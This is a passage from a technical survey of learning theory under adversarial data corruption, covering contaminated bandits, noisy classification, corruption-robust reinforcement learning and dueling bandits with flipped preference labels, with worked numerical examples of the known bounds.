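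For normally distributed rewards with standard deviation 1, Agrawal, Mathieu and colleagues (2023), in *CRIMED*, derive the gap that a learner needs under blind replacement to achieve logarithmic regret. It must exceed

2Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε))),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This is about 0.28 for ε = 10% and 1.9 for ε = 40%, and it grows without limit as ε approaches one half. Above the required gap, their algorithm achieves the smallest possible regret as T goes to infinity.

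The algorithm has to know a bound on ε. Agrawal and colleagues prove that without one, no one can construct a valid confidence interval for an arm's honest mean. The two-arm example suggests why. An observed mean of 6/11 could come from an honest mean of 6/11 with no contamination, or from an honest mean of 0.5 or 0.6 with ε = 1/11, and the data cannot distinguish these cases. A larger ε allows a wider range of honest means.

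### Effective gaps, medians and means

Altschuler, Brunel and Malek (2018), in *Best Arm Identification for Contaminated Bandits*, call this problem partial identifiability, because even infinitely many samples determine an arm's quality only up to an interval. In their example, honest rewards are uniform between −1 and 1. With ε = 10%, the adversary can add false rewards just outside this range so that the observed rewards are uniform between −1.11 and 1.11. The same data could come from honest rewards shifted by up to 0.11 in either direction.

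Let U(a) be the farthest that the adversary can move the apparent quality of arm a, and let a* be the best arm. The effective gap of arm a is

Δ̃(a) = Δ(a) − U(a*) − U(a).

Under blind replacement, the adversary can lower A's mean by 0.6ε and raise B's by 0.5ε, so the effective gap between the two arms is 0.1 − 1.1ε, which reaches zero at ε = 1/11. If any effective gap is zero or negative, no learner can guarantee finding the best arm with probability above one half. If all the gaps are positive, Altschuler and colleagues show that a version of Successive Elimination finds the best arm with about 1/Δ̃(a)² samples of each inferior arm a, up to logarithmic factors, and that this is nearly optimal.

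Some faster elimination algorithms do not carry over to the contaminated setting. They may drop the best arm as long as a nearly equal one survives, and they rely on the losses from successive replacements adding up to a small total. But each replacement there can add an undetected loss of up to the two arms' combined uncertainty.

Altschuler and colleagues measure an arm's quality by its median because their rewards may be unbounded. An adversary that controls any share ε above zero can then move an arm's mean arbitrarily far by making the false rewards large enough. The median depends only on the order of the samples, so a blind adversary with ε = 10% can move it no farther than the 44th or 56th percentile of the honest rewards, and an inspecting adversary no farther than the 40th or 60th. Medians can also be better when rewards are bounded but the range is wide. In a survey of salaries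 between zero and a million dollars, false answers from 10% of respondents could move the mean by about $100,000, while the median would stay among the salaries near the middle.

Knowing future rewards does not help the adversary much. Altschuler and colleagues consider an adversary that sees all honest rewards, and which samples it will control, before it chooses the false values. The bound on its effect on the median is the same as for an adversary that chooses those values blindly. An adversary does better only if it can choose which samples to replace.

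Medians cannot distinguish two advertisements with click rates of 30% and 20%, because both have a median of 0. Mukherjee, Chen and colleagues (2021) therefore compare means in *Mean-based Best Arm Identification in Stochastic Bandits under Reward Contamination*. They estimate each arm's mean by discarding its highest and lowest samples and averaging the rest. Their method requires the uncorrupted rewards to have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with a known scale σ. The uncertainty U is then of order σε·√log(1/ε) under blind replacement.

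The guarantee assumes that every effective gap is positive and that the learner knows an upper bound on ε below one half. The first assumption excludes exactly the cases in which the best arm is impossible to find. A learner cannot always check this assumption, for the same reason that it cannot always confirm which of two arms is better.

### When the adversary can concentrate on one arm

If ε is a share of all samples, an adversary that sees which arm the learner has chosen can use its whole share on one arm. Suppose one arm has a mean reward of 0.6 and nine others have means of 0.5. Lowering the best arm's mean to 0.5 means altering 10% of its samples, which is only 1% of the total if the learner tries all ten arms equally often. More generally, let Δ be the gap between the best arm's mean and the others. At least one of K arms gets no more than 1/K of the samples, so a share of Δ/K is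 enough to make the best arm indistinguishable from the others in some environment.

Choosing arms at random removes the factor K if the adversary is weak. *Probabilistic Sequential Shrinking* (Zhong, Cheung and Tan, 2020) studies such an adversary with a budget C proportional to T. A standard algorithm, Successive Halving, tries the remaining arms on a fixed schedule and drops the worse half after each phase. With 32 arms and a gap of 0.1, a budget slightly above 0.125% of T can make it fail at least half the time in a long game, because the adversary knows when the learner will try the best arm. A randomised version succeeds for budgets up to 0.25% of T, and a version with a single phase succeeds for budgets up to 1.25%. Zhong and colleagues also prove that no algorithm succeeds reliably on every instance once C/T exceeds 2Δ, which is 20% in this example.

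For long games, the exact limit for finding the best arm is C/T = Δ/2, or 5%, for any number of arms. Below this limit, a learner can find the best arm by picking arms uniformly at random throughout and comparing their average rewards. Apart from sampling error, a weak adversary can move each average by at most C/T, so it cannot reverse the gap Δ, which is larger than 2C/T. If C/T is above the limit, the adversary can make the best two arms look identical with the swap described in the section on proofs.

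### The same limit in classification

Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, had already used this argument for classification in 1993. Take a spam filter that learns from a folder of spam and a folder of legitimate mail. It must misclassify less than a share τ of each kind. There are four types of message, u, v, w and x, and two possible rules:

1. Under rule 1, a share τ of spam is of type u and the rest is v. A share τ of legitimate mail is of type w and the rest is x.
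2. Under rule 2, u and w change places.
3. Chance opens a share ε of each folder to the adversary. Under rule 1, it puts w into the spam folder and u into the legitimate one. Under rule 2, it does the reverse.
4. If ε = τ/(1 + τ), each folder contains equal shares of u and w under both rules, and the filter cannot tell the rules apart.

The filter must treat u as spam under rule 1 and as legitimate mail under rule 2, so under one of the rules it misclassifies at least a share τ of one kind of mail. The algebra is the same as for the two arms, with the permitted error in place of the gap, so the threshold for τ = 10% is again 1/11.

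Kearns and Li call this malicious noise, although chance picks which samples are corrupted. *PAC Learning with Nasty Noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 2002) introduced the inspecting version, in which the adversary sees the whole sample before choosing what to replace. Altschuler and colleagues use "malicious" for this inspecting adversary. If a learner must give a definite answer for every input, the lowest error it can guarantee is about ε/(1 − ε) under malicious noise and 2ε under nasty noise. An error of 10% corresponds to ε = 1/11 under malicious noise and ε = 5% under nasty noise, the same thresholds as for the two arms.

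The difference between the two kinds of noise can be much larger for learners with limited computing time. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves this under a standard cryptographic assumption. For any factor r, there is a problem with uniformly distributed inputs that a polynomial-time learner can solve with a constant rate of malicious noise, but on which no polynomial-time learner reaches 51% accuracy with nasty noise at a rate r times lower. This separation disappears if the learner must cope with every distribution of inputs.

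### What a learner can promise above the threshold

A learner that cannot find the best arm can still avoid much worse ones. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the arm with the highest observed mean has, in the long run, a true mean within ε/(1 − ε) of the best arm's under blind replacement and within 2ε under inspection. These limits don't depend on the number of arms. For ε = 10%, they are about 0.11 and 0.2.

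For two arms, random choice halves the worst expected loss. Let d be the observed mean of A minus that of B. Under blind replacement, the honest difference lies between (d − ε)/(1 − ε) and (d + ε)/(1 − ε), so either arm may be better if d is between −ε and ε. A learner that chooses A with probability ½(1 + d/ε) has the same expected loss at both ends of this range:

(ε² − d²)/(2ε(1 − ε)) ≤ ½·ε/(1 − ε).

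Suppose ε = 10% and the observed means are 0.56 for arm A and 0.53 for arm B. The learner should choose A 65% of the time, which limits its average loss to at most 0.051 per round. If it always chose A, it could lose 0.078 per round.

*Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) proves the corresponding result for classification. If the learner can randomize its answers, the best possible error under malicious noise is ½·ε/(1 − ε), half the previous limit. Under nasty noise, it is ε if the learner knows how often each input occurs and 1.5ε if it doesn't. The old limit of 2ε for nasty noise comes from two rules that disagree only on one input, which makes up a 2ε share of the data. The adversary changes half of that input's labels, so they look like coin tosses under both rules. A fixed answer on that input is always wrong under one of the rules, while a random answer is wrong half the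 time under either.

### The barrier at one half

When half the samples are contaminated, the best arm cannot be found even if the honest distributions are far apart. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) explain this by symmetry in *Learning from Untrusted Data*. The adversary can draw its half of the samples from a copy of the honest distribution shifted by a large amount, and the learner cannot tell which half is real. At lower fractions the adversary cannot simulate a complete alternative data set, so it has to blend false samples with honest ones to hide a difference.

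The learner can still return a short list of answers, at least one of which is approximately right. If a share α of the data is honest, each candidate must fit roughly that share of the data, so the list needs only about 1/α widely different candidates, or five if 20% of the data is honest. Charikar and colleagues prove that a learner can produce such a list when estimating a mean in many dimensions. If the variance of the honest samples is at most σ² in every direction, one candidate is within order σ/√α of the true mean, up to logarithmic factors.

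This helps in a bandit problem only if honest rewards vary little compared with the differences between arms. For an arm that pays 0 or 1 with equal probability, σ is 0.5, and with α = 20% the permitted error is about 1.1 even without the constant, which is more than the range of rewards. The number of candidates also depends on the form of the data. If each data point is one person's scores for all the arms, the learner gets about five candidate score tables, each perhaps with a different best arm. If each data point concerns a single arm, each arm has its own list, and two arms with five candidates each give 25 combinations.

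A few trusted samples can identify the right candidate. Charikar and colleagues estimate that choosing from a list of m candidates takes on the order of log m trusted samples. The chosen answer can be no more accurate than the best candidate on the list. Earlier algorithms produced only rough candidates, so *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) studies how accurate a list can be.

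Verified samples help much less when the candidate arms have similar mean rewards. For arms with means 0.6 and 0.5, blind replacement at a fraction of 1/11 removes all information about which arm is better from the untrusted samples. The learner must then identify the better arm from verified samples alone, which takes on the order of 1/Δ² = 100 samples per arm, where Δ = 0.1 is the gap between the means.

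## Losses in reinforcement learning that more data cannot remove

In offline reinforcement learning, the learner must use a fixed log of past decisions to choose a policy, without trying anything itself. This suits fields such as medicine and self-driving cars, where letting a half-trained program experiment could kill people. If an adversary has altered a fraction ε of the log, the number of false records grows with the log's length, and the learner can remain well short of the best policy however much data it has.

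The log consists of tuples (s, a, r, s′), which record a state, an action, the reward and the next state. A distribution ν gives each state–action pair's share of the log, and coverage is good if no relevant pair is rare. The adversary inspects the log and arbitrarily replaces up to a fraction ε of the tuples. Each episode has H steps, and the mean reward at each step is between 0 and 1, so no policy has a value above H.

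Most of the results concern linear decision processes. Each pair has a known vector φ(s, a) of d features, and there are an unknown vector θ and unknown vectors μ(s′) such that

mean reward = ⟨φ(s, a), θ⟩ and P(s′ | s, a) = ⟨φ(s, a), μ(s′)⟩.

A process with S states and A actions is the special case d = SA, in which each state-action pair has its own feature.

*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) proves that no algorithm can guarantee a gap to the best policy smaller than order dHε. This holds even if the learner designs ν, the log is unlimited and the adversary falsifies only rewards.

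### An attack on the least-sampled pair

Suppose a platform chooses among 20 advertisements and a visit lasts 10 page views. The state never changes, so there are 20 state–action pairs. Some advertisement, B, accounts for at most 5% of the log. An adversary who may alter 1% of the log can therefore alter at least 20% of B's records.

In environment 1, visitors click on advertisement A 10% of the time and never on any other. In environment 2, they also click on B 20% of the time, but the adversary deletes these clicks, which make up at most about 1% of the log, so the platform sees the same kind of log in both environments. Always showing B loses 0.1 clicks per view in environment 1, and always showing A loses the same amount in environment 2. Either policy can therefore lose 1 of a possible 10 clicks per visit, a loss of dHε/2.

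A platform that shows A and B equally often loses only 0.5 clicks per visit in each environment, so the detailed proof has a smaller constant than this sketch. The adversary can offset this by altering records in both environments. If A has a click rate of 20%, and B has a rate of 0% in environment 1 and 40% in environment 2, altering a fifth of B's records can make B's rate look like 20% in both. Every policy, including a mixed one, then loses at least 1 click per visit in one of the environments.

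The number of falsified clicks is random, so the adversary again needs a budget slightly above the expected number to be almost certain of success. Zhang and colleagues need the attack to succeed only with probability 1/4.

To handle many states, the proof arranges them in a tree and lets the learner repeat a rewarded action until the episode ends, which preserves the factor H. The proof does not cover the case where the least-sampled state-action pair leads to another state, so the learner cannot repeat it. Restricting the attack to repeatable pairs, which are at least half of the total, fixes this and weakens the bound by at most a factor of two.

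The adversary can plan this attack from ν before it sees the log. The platform's best defense is to sample all pairs equally often, but this gives each pair only 1/d of the records. With 100 pairs and ε = 1%, the adversary can falsify every record of one pair, leaving no information about that pair in the log.

### Why the number of pairs matters

Robust mean estimation means estimating the average of d-dimensional data points when some of them are false. For well-behaved distributions, the error need not grow with d. Each data point contains all d coordinates, so falsifying 1% of the points falsifies 1% of the evidence about each coordinate. If every record in the platform's log showed how a visitor responded to all 20 advertisements, altering 1% of the records could shift each click rate by at most one percentage point. The platform would then lose at most 0.2 clicks per visit.

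Each tuple in an offline log describes only one state-action pair. Zhang and colleagues compare the log to a mixture of SA separate estimation problems. The adversary can concentrate all its corruption on one of these problems, raising the contamination there from ε to dε.

The factor d disappears if the records that can be falsified are chosen at random, because each pair then has about the same share of false records. Maity and Mitra (2025), in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, study this case for Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run value of each pair and updates the estimate as experience arrives. They prove that an error of order √ε in these values is unavoidable. Their own algorithm's error also had a √ε term, but that term grew as the least-visited pair became rarer. Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward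 and State Corruption via Batching*, remove this dependence by collecting rewards in batches and updating the estimates only once per batch. The new algorithm also tolerates false next states, but their proof that its error is of the best possible order covers only false rewards.

The square root arises because these two papers allow rare, very large rewards. Suppose an action gives a reward of 10 in 1% of cases and 0 otherwise. Its mean reward is 0.1 and its variance is about 1. An adversary with ε = 1% can make an action that always gives 0 look exactly the same. In general, if rewards have standard deviation σ, corruption leaves an uncertainty of about σ√ε in their mean. If the learner knows that rewards lie in a fixed range, the uncertainty falls to order ε.

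### False transitions do more damage

Zhang and colleagues' proof uses only false rewards, but false next states can cause larger losses. Suppose there are ten advertisements, every page view earns 1, and some advertisements drive visitors away for good. Advertisement A drives away 10% of its viewers, while B drives away either none or 20%. B makes up at most a tenth of the log, so altering 1% of the log can make B appear to drive away 10% of its viewers in either case.

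A ten-view visit is worth 10 if nobody leaves, about 6.5 if 10% of the remaining visitors leave after each view, and about 4.5 if 20% do. If A drives away 10% after each view, a platform that settles on A loses about 3.5 when B drives nobody away, and one that settles on B loses about 2 when B drives away 20%. If only the rewards were false, settling on the wrong one of ten advertisements would lose about 1.

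The loss is larger because visitors may leave after any view, and each departure loses all the remaining views. As long as dHε is below about 1, false transitions raise the lower bound on the loss from order dHε to order dH²ε.

### Logs with poor coverage

If B makes up a share ν(B) of the log, the adversary can alter a fraction ε/ν(B) of B's records. In the example with 20 advertisements, if B makes up 2% of the log, the adversary can alter half of B's records, and the floor for false rewards rises from 1 to 2.5 clicks per visit.

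Ye and colleagues prove a floor that depends explicitly on coverage, in the same 2024 paper as their regret bound for corrupted transitions. Their log contains T episodes, each with a total reward of at most 1. As in their online result, C limits the sum of the relative changes in transition probabilities at each step. A coefficient Cov measures how well the log can distinguish between candidate models of the transitions. Every learner's expected shortfall is then at least of order

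C/(Cov·T)

on some instance, once T is at least of order C/Cov and large enough for visit counts to stay near their averages.

The proof reuses the four-state environment, in which the learner passes through a decision state at most once per episode. The good action now succeeds with probability ½ + η and the others with probability ½ − η. The logged data nearly always contain one particular action, which is not the good one. Whenever the good action does occur, the adversary makes it look like the others, so the learner can only guess which action is good.

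Suppose there are ten actions, 20 steps, a million episodes and η = 0.1. If the collector took each of the nine rarer actions 1% of the time, the good action for a given step occurs at most about 500 times in the log. Hiding each occurrence uses 0.5 units of corruption, so C = 250 is enough to hide them all. A learner that then guesses among the nine loses about 0.11 per episode on average. At 0.1% instead of 1%, 25 units would cause the same loss.

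Ye and colleagues also give an algorithm for known C whose corruption term is of order CH/(Cov·T), larger than the lower bound by a factor of H. They suspect that the coverage coefficient, which is of order 1/H in these environments, accounts for the missing factor.

### Why a learner has to know ε

Zhang and colleagues' second impossibility result concerns a learner that does not know ε and whose log covers some actions poorly. No algorithm can approach the best policy on every clean log as the log grows and also be robust to contamination. Suppose a log of a million page views shows A about 990,000 times, with clicks on half of these views. It shows B slightly fewer than 10,000 times, with a click every time. The log has two possible explanations:

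1. The log is clean and visitors always click on B. An algorithm that becomes optimal on clean logs has to choose B.
2. Visitors never click on B, and the adversary has falsified all of B's records, which make up just under 1% of the log. The algorithm sees the same log, chooses B again and loses 0.5 clicks per view.

More generally, suppose B makes up a share p ≥ ε of the log. The adversary can make a click rate of ½ − ε/(2p) look like ½ + ε/(2p), so the algorithm loses ε/(2p). When p = ε, the loss is ½, however small ε is.

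A learner that knew ε was 1% would choose A, because all the evidence for B could be false. It would lose nothing under the second explanation and 0.5 per view under the first. A guarantee that weakens with poor coverage would allow that loss, because the log contains so little data on B.

The argument resembles the replay against bandit learners that do not know the corruption budget. The bandit learner neglects B because trying it adds to the regret, whereas here the person who collected the log neglected it. An online learner judged only on its final policy can avoid the problem by showing B in half of all views. An adversary who corrupts 1% of all views can then corrupt at most 2% of B's views.

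### How close offline algorithms come

With finitely many states and an evenly sampled log, a learner can match the order of the floor for false transitions by planning with the average rewards and transition frequencies in the log. Given unlimited data, corruption shifts each mean reward by at most dε and each next-state distribution by at most dε in total variation. The learner therefore misjudges the value of any policy by at most dε·H(H + 1)/2, and the policy it chooses falls short of the best by at most dε·H(H + 1).

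For linear processes, Zhang and colleagues work backwards from the last step and estimate values with a regression method that resists outliers. Let ξ be the smallest average squared component of the features in any direction. For separate pairs, ξ is the least-sampled pair's share of the data, and it never exceeds 1/d. If the rewards have noise of size σ, the shortfall that remains with unlimited data is of order (σ + H)·H²ε/ξ, which is at least of order H³dε. With d = 20, H = 10 and ε = 1%, this is about 200, but the shortfall can never exceed 10, so the guarantee is vacuous in the example. The bound has the right dependence on d and ε, and the algorithm can run without ε or ξ as inputs, provided that its regression method does not need ε. This does not contradict the impossibility result, because ε/ξ is about 1 in that log, which makes the guarantee vacuous there too.

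*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2023) comes closer by giving less weight to unusual observations. For n episodes and total corruption ζ, its corruption term is of order dζ/n in linear problems with good coverage. If the adversary corrupts a fraction ε of all steps, ζ is at most nHε. The term is then dHε when the total reward per episode is at most 1, and dH²ε when the reward at each step can be 1, which is the same order as the lower bound for false transitions. However, the learner has to know ζ. The adversary here acts during data collection, so a false state also changes which actions the collector takes next.

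When the log lacks full coverage, Zhang and colleagues compare the learner with any policy that the log covers reasonably well. Let κ measure how much more often that policy visits some part of the process than the log does. When state-action pairs are treated separately, κ is the largest ratio of the policy's visit frequency to the log's. The algorithm lowers its value estimates where the log has little data, and its remaining shortfall is of order H²d·√(κε). It needs ε, or a close upper bound on it, to set the size of this reduction.

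The √ε comes from the size of this allowance. For a pair that makes up a fraction ν of the log, corruption can shift the estimate by about Hε/ν, but the algorithm allows for H√(ε/ν). With ν = 5% and ε = 1%, it subtracts about 0.45H where 0.2H would be enough. An allowance like Hε/ν fails in linear problems because it grows too fast when the log contains little data in some direction. Zhang and colleagues' simulations suggest that neither formula is tight. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) has the same division between ε and √ε for preference data.

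### Online learning with a constant share of false episodes

An online learner can choose which data to collect, but it still cannot avoid some loss when a constant fraction of episodes is corrupted. In *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) let an adversary see the learner's actions and then falsify rewards and next states in up to a fraction ε of all episodes. They prove a lower bound of order Hε on the loss, where H is the episode length, using an example with two actions. One action leads to a good state rather than a bad one with probability ½, and the other does so with probability ½ + ε/2 or ½ − ε/2, depending on the environment. Every later step gives a reward of 1 in the good state and 0 in the bad state.

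To make one environment look like the other, the adversary must change the outcome in a fraction ε of the episodes in which the learner takes the second action. A wrong choice reduces the chance of reaching the good state by ε/2 and loses about Hε/2 in reward, which is 0.05 for H = 10 and ε = 1%. The paper discounts rewards by a factor γ at each step, so its bound is ε/(2(1 − γ)), with 1/(1 − γ) in place of H.

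In their offline paper, Zhang and colleagues call this the best known online lower bound and leave open whether it is tight. It is not tight against an adversary that sees the actions, because the adversary can concentrate its changes on one rarely taken action, as it can on one arm of a bandit. Suppose there are 20 actions, and 19 of them lead to the good state with probability 0.5 while the other does so with probability 0.6. If the learner takes the better action in no more than a tenth of the episodes, the adversary can make it look no better than the rest by changing about 1% of all episodes. A wrong choice then loses about 0.9, or 18 times the earlier figure.

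For finitely many states and a known ε, the best online algorithms match the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. The upper and lower regret bounds of Wu and colleagues, described in the section on corrupted transitions, are both of order SAC, where C is the number of corrupted episodes. With C = εT and rewards of up to 1 per step, the average loss per episode is of order SAHε for ε up to about 1/(2SA). A policy drawn at random from those the algorithm has used has the same expected loss.

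Problems with too many states for a table usually call for policy gradient methods, which improve a policy in small steps. Zhang and colleagues analyze three of them, on the assumption that the value of each action is linear in known features. None reaches a loss proportional to ε:

| Method | Further requirements | Corruption term | Power of ε at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| natural policy gradient | a starting distribution that covers the best policy's states; false rewards between 0 and 1 | √ε | 0.10 |
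| filtered policy gradient | the same starting distribution; false rewards of any size | ε^(1/4) | 0.32 |
| policy gradient with its own exploration | known ε; false rewards between 0 and 1 | d²·ε^(1/7) | 0.52 |

The first two rows omit factors that depend on the horizon, the number of actions and the starting distribution. For finitely many states, the first term is of order H^(5/2)·√(Aκε), which is more than 30 when H = 10 and ε = 1%, again on a scale with a maximum of 10. The first two methods do not need to know ε because their guarantees apply to the final policy, so they can keep collecting data from the starting distribution without counting the losses during collection.

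The filtered method did much better in experiments than its guarantee suggests. Zhang and colleagues trained six simulated robots and corrupted 1% of the episodes by reversing the rewards and multiplying them by up to 64. A standard policy gradient method failed on all six, while the filtered version did about as well as on clean data. In a separate demonstration with a multiplier of 100, the standard method taught a simulated cheetah to run backwards. Very large false rewards are the easiest to filter out, so these results are weak evidence of how the method handles subtler attacks.

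## Corrupted comparisons in dueling bandits and preference learning

People often find it easier to say which of two things they prefer than to score either one. Dueling bandits model learning from these comparisons. In each round, the learner shows two options, a and b, and sees only a label recording which one won. For example, a film site might record which of two films a visitor chooses, or a company might ask people to pick the better of two chatbot answers. Here the adversary corrupts feedback by flipping labels, and its budget C is the number it may flip.

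A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option more than half the time. There may not be one, since visitors can on the whole prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Many papers rule out such cycles by giving each option an unknown score r(a) and assuming that

P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)).

The link function σ increases with the difference in scores and satisfies σ(x) + σ(−x) = 1, so when two options have equal scores, each is preferred with probability 1/2. σ is usually the logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), under which an option that scores 0.85 higher is preferred with probability 70%. Regret in round t is the combined shortfall of the two options shown, 2r(a*) − r(a_t) − r(b_t), where a* is the best option.

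### What one flip hides

If the scores of two options differ by 1, the better one wins 73% of the time under the logistic link. An adversary that sees the labels can make each option win half the time by flipping 23% of them. If the learner saw numerical scores instead, the adversary would have to change the better option's score by 1 every time. A budget of 1,000 can therefore hide the difference for about 4,300 comparisons but only 1,000 numerical scores.

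Hiding a score difference of Δ takes an average of σ(Δ) − ½ flips per comparison, which is never more than ½. For small Δ this is about κΔ, where κ is the slope of the link function σ. A budget of C flips then lasts for about C/(κΔ) comparisons, and the loss is of order C/κ. The slope of the logistic link is at most ¼, so a flip does at least about four times as much harm as a unit change to a score. If regret is measured in win probabilities, this extra harm disappears, because the gap is then σ(Δ) − ½ and the loss is of order C.

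### One good option among d

Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, study scores that are linear in d known features. Their adversary is strong: it sees the pair and the true label before deciding whether to flip. They prove that every learner, even one that knows C, has regret of at least order

(d√T + dC)/κ

on some instance, where κ is now the smallest slope of the link over all possible score differences. The corruption term is the dC known from numerical rewards, divided by κ.

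The d√T term comes from noise alone. Each entry of the parameter vector is ±√(d/T)/20, and T comparisons are too few to determine most of the signs. For κ = 1, regret is therefore at least d√T/40, which is 2,500 for 100 features and a million rounds.

The dC term comes from a hidden option, as it does for numerical rewards:

1. The options are the d coordinate vectors. One of them has a score of ¼ and the others have a score of 0. The link is σ(x) = ½ + x, so the good option wins three quarters of its comparisons and all other pairs are tied.
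2. Whenever the learner shows the good option, the adversary replaces the label with a coin toss. It stops after C such comparisons.
3. Each round shows two options, so dC/4 rounds fill dC/2 places. At least half the options have then filled fewer than C places each. If the good option is one of them, the learner has seen nothing but coin tosses.

With d = 100 and C = 1,000, this takes 25,000 rounds, and the learner has lost at least 12,250.

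This count is conservative, because the adversary can turn a 75% win rate into a tie by flipping only one comparison in four. If it flips only as often as necessary, 1,000 flips hide the good option for about 4,000 comparisons. Averaging over which option is good, as in the section on multi-armed bandits, then gives a loss of about C(d − 1)/2, or 49,500, in a game of at least 200,000 rounds.

To get the factor 1/κ, Di and colleagues flatten the link and stretch the features by 1/κ, which makes the features longer than their upper bound allows. An adversary that flips comparisons only as often as necessary can get the same factor without stretching the features. If the good option has a score of 1 and the link is ½ + κx, the adversary needs only κ flips per comparison on average. The loss is then about C(d − 1)/(2κ), provided the game lasts about dC/(2κ) rounds.

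### Choosing a pair under attack

The matching algorithm of Di and colleagues adapts He and colleagues' weighted regression to comparisons. It estimates the scores by maximum likelihood, again with less weight on uncertain observations, and shows the pair that maximizes

s(a) + s(b) + β·u(a, b),

where s is the estimated score, u(a, b) is the uncertainty about the difference between the two scores, and β is large enough to cover the estimation error.

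This rule keeps the regret small because replacing either option with the best one, a*, cannot increase the total. Replacing b gives s(a*) + β·u(a, a*) ≤ s(b) + β·u(a, b). The true shortfall of a is at most s(a*) − s(a) + β·u(a, a*), and therefore at most s(b) − s(a) + β·u(a, b). By the same argument, the shortfall of b is at most s(a) − s(b) + β·u(a, b). The estimated scores cancel in the sum, so the regret in the round is at most 2β·u(a, b). The algorithm therefore has large regret only in rounds where it shows an informative pair. Its total regret is Õ((d√T + dC)/κ) when C is known. When C is unknown, the learner must guess it, as with numerical rewards.

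For the logistic link, κ can be very small. If the parameter vector has length up to B, score differences can reach 2B, and for B = 3 the factor 1/κ is about 405. Di and colleagues give a second algorithm that removes κ from the leading √T term by using the slope at each comparison, which is close to ¼ once the learner mostly compares good options with similar scores. The algorithm's corruption term is still dBC/κ, about 1,200·dC for B = 3, because the adversary can save its flips for comparisons where the slope is small.

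The proof of the lower bound uses a link with the same slope everywhere, so it does not show that the logistic link requires such a large term. Under the logistic link, an adversary needs 0.45 flips per comparison to hide a coordinate vector with a score of 3, so this argument proves a loss of only about 3.3·dC.

### A finite list of options

In *Stochastic Dueling Bandits with Adversarial Corruption*, Agarwal, Agarwal and Patil (2021) study K options without features. Their adversary is weak because it corrupts the outcomes before the learner picks a pair. For a learner that does not know C, they prove an upper bound with a corruption term of order K²C/Δ, where Δ is the smallest amount by which the Condorcet winner's probability of beating a rival exceeds ½. Saha and Gaillard reduce this term to 2C for regret averaged over runs and measured in win probabilities. With ten options, a Δ of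 0.1 and C = 1,000, the term falls from a million to 2,000.

Saha and Gaillard run two copies of Zimmert and Seldin's bandit algorithm against each other. Each copy picks one of the two options in each duel and counts a lost duel as a loss of 1. Each copy's losses change as the other copy changes its choices, but the algorithm tolerates arbitrary changes. The expected regret in the dueling bandit is the average of the two copies' regrets.

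Both of these results are upper bounds. The lower bound that Saha and Gaillard cite, of order Σ_a log T/Δ(a), is for uncorrupted comparisons. A lower bound of C/2 follows from the usual two-environment argument, in which two leading options beat all the others equally often and one of the two beats the other with probability ½ + Δ. The adversary can hide which is better by falsifying only the duel between them, which takes Δ flips per round on average. This works for any K, so 2C has the right order. Saha and Gaillard's C adds up the changes to all of the winner's duels, including those the learner does not show, so an adversary that falsifies nine duels in one round adds nine units to C.

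A strong adversary can force a regret of order KC, because K separate options are the case d = K of the hidden-option construction.

If preferences may change arbitrarily from round to round, the achievable regret depends on the benchmark. Saha and Gaillard's algorithm has regret of order √(KT) against any fixed option. In *Adversarial Dueling Bandits*, Saha, Koren and Mansour (2021) compare the learner with the Borda winner, the option with the highest average win rate over all opponents. They prove upper and lower bounds of order K^(1/3)·T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. For K = 10 options and T = 1,000,000 rounds, the two rates are about 3,200 and 21,500. The Borda benchmark is harder because an option's average includes its results against poor opponents, which the learner can measure only by showing poor options.

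### Labellers who improve with practice

*Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback* (Cheng, Yao and colleagues, 2024) models errors from people who misjudge their own preferences at first and improve over time, rather than from an attacker. In round t, an error of at most c·t^(ρ−1) distorts the difference in utility between the two options, and the link function turns the distorted difference into a win probability. With c = 1 and ρ = 0.75, the limit is 1 in the first round, 0.1 in round 10,000 and about 0.03 in round 1,000,000. The errors may be adversarial within this limit, and their total over T rounds is at most of order T^ρ.

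Cheng and colleagues state that every learner has regret

Ω(d·max(√T, T^ρ))

on some instance, even if it knows ρ. (The abstract gives the bound without the factor d.) The options here are points in d-dimensional space, and utility falls off at least quadratically around a single best point. For a million rounds and ρ = 0.75, T^ρ is about 31,600, while √T is 1,000.

A one-dimensional example shows where the T^ρ comes from. Let options be numbers between −x and x, and let the utility of a be θa − a²/2, where θ is either x or −x. The best option is a = θ. Two options a and a′ differ in utility by θ(a − a′) − (a² − a′²)/2, and an error of at most 2x² can cancel the first term, which hides θ completely. If x² = ½·c·T^(ρ−1), this error stays within the limit even in the last round, when the limit is lowest, so the falling limit doesn't help the learner. The learner can then only guess θ, and on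 average it loses at least x²/2 on each option it shows, or c·T^ρ/2 over T rounds with two options each.

The proof by Cheng and colleagues does not establish the factor d in the T^ρ term. It uses a different adversary to hide each coordinate of θ, then adds up the losses as if a single adversary had hidden all d coordinates. A single adversary would need larger errors to hide them all at once, and shrinking the entries of θ to compensate cancels the factor d. One step of the argument, for linear numerical rewards, also conflicts with the upper bound of Liu and colleagues, under which errors that stay within a limit for every action count as weak corruption and add only order √d·C to the regret.

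For known ρ, Cheng and colleagues give an algorithm with regret Õ(d·max(√T, T^ρ)), so T^ρ is the right power of T. The algorithm compares its current option with a random nearby one and adjusts the current option based on the result.

With a suitable step size, this method also works when the errors do not decay and their total is unknown. Its regret is then of order d√T without corruption and stays sublinear as long as the total error is below order T^(3/4). In the replay against two separate arms, a total of order √T was enough to cause linear regret. Here the loss near the best point grows only with the square of the distance, so a learner with regret of order √T can keep comparing points about T^(−1/4) apart. To hide which direction is better, the adversary must distort each of these comparisons by order T^(−1/4), which adds up to order T^(3/4) over T rounds.

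### How many false labels produce a tie

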